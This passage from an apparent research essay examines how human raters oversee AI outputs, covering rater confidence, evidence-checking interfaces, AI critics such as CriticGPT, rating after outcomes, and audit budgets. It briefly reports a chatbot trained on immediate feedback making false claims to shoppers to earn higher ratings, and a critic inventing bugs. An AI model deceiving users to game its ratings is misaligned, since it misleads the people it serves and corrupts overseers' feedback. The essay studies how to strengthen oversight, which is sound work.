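| Confidence in their edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Ease of use (average rating) | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust in the AI and ease of use fell significantly, but people edited the draft no more than before, and their confidence in the result barely changed. More than half mentioned time pressure, since the guidance was to spend about 20 minutes on each task. One participant said the limit had made them depend on the AI more and check less.

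The study is small, and the researchers excluded 12 of its 38 participants, some because the system was too slow. The amount of editing is also a crude measure, since a good draft needs few changes. Even so, an overseer shouldn't assume that raters who can see the evidence have used it.

An interface can record whether raters at least opened the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Each claim came with two evidence documents that opened with a click. Of those who saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty, 83% opened both documents for every claim. Of those who also saw a written explanation, 55% or 57% did, depending on the type of explanation.

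The explanations had no detectable effect on people's confidence or on how often they relied on wrong verdicts. Many people therefore looked at less of the evidence and felt just as sure. That may have been efficient, since some explanations summarised the documents well. It is still a reason to record confidence and checking separately, because a rater's confidence may not show how much evidence they opened.

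### AI critics that point out flaws

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, an AI critic that reads a program and lists possible faults. It caught many more of the bugs inserted into programs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those by human reviewers 63% of the time.

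The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did. Contractors who edited its critiques removed some, but not all, of these false or trivial complaints, and the edited critiques were more thorough than those from contractors working alone.

One further test comes closer than the rest of this research to auditing confident ratings. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these reviews agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

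If each error costs $100 and each check costs $10, reviewing a flagged answer would have an expected benefit of $24, compared with $6 for a random answer rated "flawless". Using a critic to choose which confident ratings to audit could therefore make a money-losing policy worthwhile.

That calculation assumes that every lowered rating corrected a real error, which McAleese and colleagues couldn't verify. Part of the gap may come from the critique persuading the second reviewer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI assistant. An overseer could measure this problem by adding invented criticisms to correct answers and counting how many ratings fall. A critic's mistakes may also be systematic, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that new consistent biases in the labels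 could make training worse.

### Rating after the consequences are known

Sometimes the easiest check is to wait for the outcome. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people lowered their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback once they learned the outcome. At that point, a rater only has to notice that the television lacks the promised resolution, without having to detect the false claim itself.

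Real outcomes may take months to appear, so Liang and colleagues simulated them during training. Because the simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed, raising false hopes could no longer improve its rating. Without further training, the resulting model scored 0.50 on a separate test of how well models avoid false statements, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback.

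The method works only when someone can reliably observe or simulate the consequences. It also provides more information about approvals than about rejections. In the human experiment, people who bought nothing never found out whether they had turned down a suitable product, and a company that rejects a correct program won't see it succeed. An overseer who relies on outcomes would need to test some rejected outputs too, or raters could become too strict without anyone noticing.

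When outcomes take time to appear, the overseer can store the record and reopen it later. If a contract fails because of a clause the rater had marked as unchecked, the record shows that the missing check mattered. After enough cases, the overseer would know which unchecked claims do the most damage and could assign them a higher L.

### Asking raters to predict each other's answers

All these methods need an outside source of truth or a capable critic. Dražen Prelec of MIT devised a method that needs neither. Each rater gives a verdict and predicts how other raters will vote. The overseer picks the verdict that was more popular than the raters predicted, even if it is in the minority.

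Suppose seven of ten raters approve an answer that contains a convincing but false statistic, and three reject it. The seven expect 90% of raters to approve. The three, who know the statistic is a common myth, expect 80% to approve. The average predicted rejection rate is therefore 13%. The actual rate is 30%, so rejection is "surprisingly popular" and the method selects it. This works because raters who recognise an error often know that others will miss it, while those who miss it don't suspect there is one.

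Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy reported in 2017 that this rule made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting, on questions that ranged from US state capitals to images of skin lesions. It could help with questions like Koriat's misleading ones, where weighting votes by confidence would make the result worse. But participants in Prelec's tests weren't grading AI outputs, and the method fails if nobody in the group knows the truth. It also needs several raters per output, so it is more practical for a small audit pool than for every rating.

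### How raters might respond

Raters who earn more by working faster have a reason to tick "checked" without checking. Asking for the sentence or test result that supports each claim makes this harder, and logs of which documents a rater opened can expose the most obvious cases. But raters can open a page without reading it, or have an AI fill in the quotations. A better test is to include some answers whose cited source contradicts the claim. A rater who checks only half the time has about a 3% chance of catching all five contradictions in a set of five.

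Adding questions to a form doesn't guarantee more careful work either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final assessment, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if its most important step failed, and others had to do both. None of these groups accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who just clicked "Proceed". The questions made people reflect on the plan, whereas the record requires them to compare a claim with a source, and it isn't yet known whether that works better.

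Raters may also understate their confidence to avoid audits. If the overseer audits confident, unchecked ratings heavily, a rater who feels 95% sure can write 85%. If doubtful ratings bring extra work, raters may overstate their confidence instead. A proper scoring rule on the seeded answers would give raters a reason to report honestly, and the overseer can make sure that audits don't take up raters' time or reduce their pay. The routing rule also partly adjusts. If many unchecked 95% ratings become 85% ratings, they move to the doubtful, unchecked group, which the overseer already audits, and the measured error rates change accordingly.

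Payment alone won't make most raters admit ignorance. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, putting money at stake raised the share of people with AI advice who declined to answer from 1% to 7%. With neither AI advice nor money at stake, 35% declined. Stakes also made people more willing to override wrong advice, so they may still reduce false approvals.

The strongest practical objection to the record is the time it takes. Suppose a second check takes ten minutes and the record adds one minute to each rating. Then 1,000 records take as long as 100 second checks, which is the entire budget in the example. The overseer catches 15 errors with the record and 100 checks, but without the record could make 200 checks, 100 on the doubtful ratings and 100 on random confident ones, and catch 16. At this budget, the record is worth having only if it takes less than about 45 seconds per rating.

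The record is more useful when more time is available. An overseer with the record and 250 checks catches 36 errors, but would catch 22 by spending the same total time on 350 checks without the record. An overseer who can make few checks should therefore log as much as possible automatically, or ask for full records only on outputs where an error would have serious consequences.

Finally, a check can strengthen a wrong belief, as web research did for Recchia and colleagues' participants. If the protocol counted any research as a check, those ratings would be marked "checked" and escape most audits. To prevent this, a check should count as complete only if the source could have shown the claim to be false. For a claim that a deadline is 30 days, reading the statute would count, but finding nothing against the claim would not. If random audits of checked ratings still find many errors, the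 rule will direct more second checks to that group.

### The protocol as a whole

No published study appears to have tested the whole protocol. The closest is the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, which tried nine forms of assistance for human raters. It has a working routing rule, known answers and a realistic task. But it routes by the AI's confidence and doesn't use the raters' own confidence or checks to decide what needs a second look. Jain and colleagues also chose their confidence threshold from among those that gave the highest accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

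A direct test would randomly assign raters to two groups. One group would state a verdict and their confidence in it, and doubtful ratings would be escalated. The other would fill in the full record, and their ratings would follow the routing rule. Both groups would need the same total working time, including time spent on records, and would judge outputs with natural errors already known to the researchers. The main result would be the number of errors left after all second checks, with confident errors counted separately.

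If the invented figures were right, the larger budget and one-minute records would leave 24 errors per 1,000 ratings under the full protocol and 38 under the simpler one. Such a trial would need about 2,400 ratings in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more if raters differ a lot in skill. With the smaller budget, the two groups would have almost the same error rate, and a trial of any practical size would probably find no difference.
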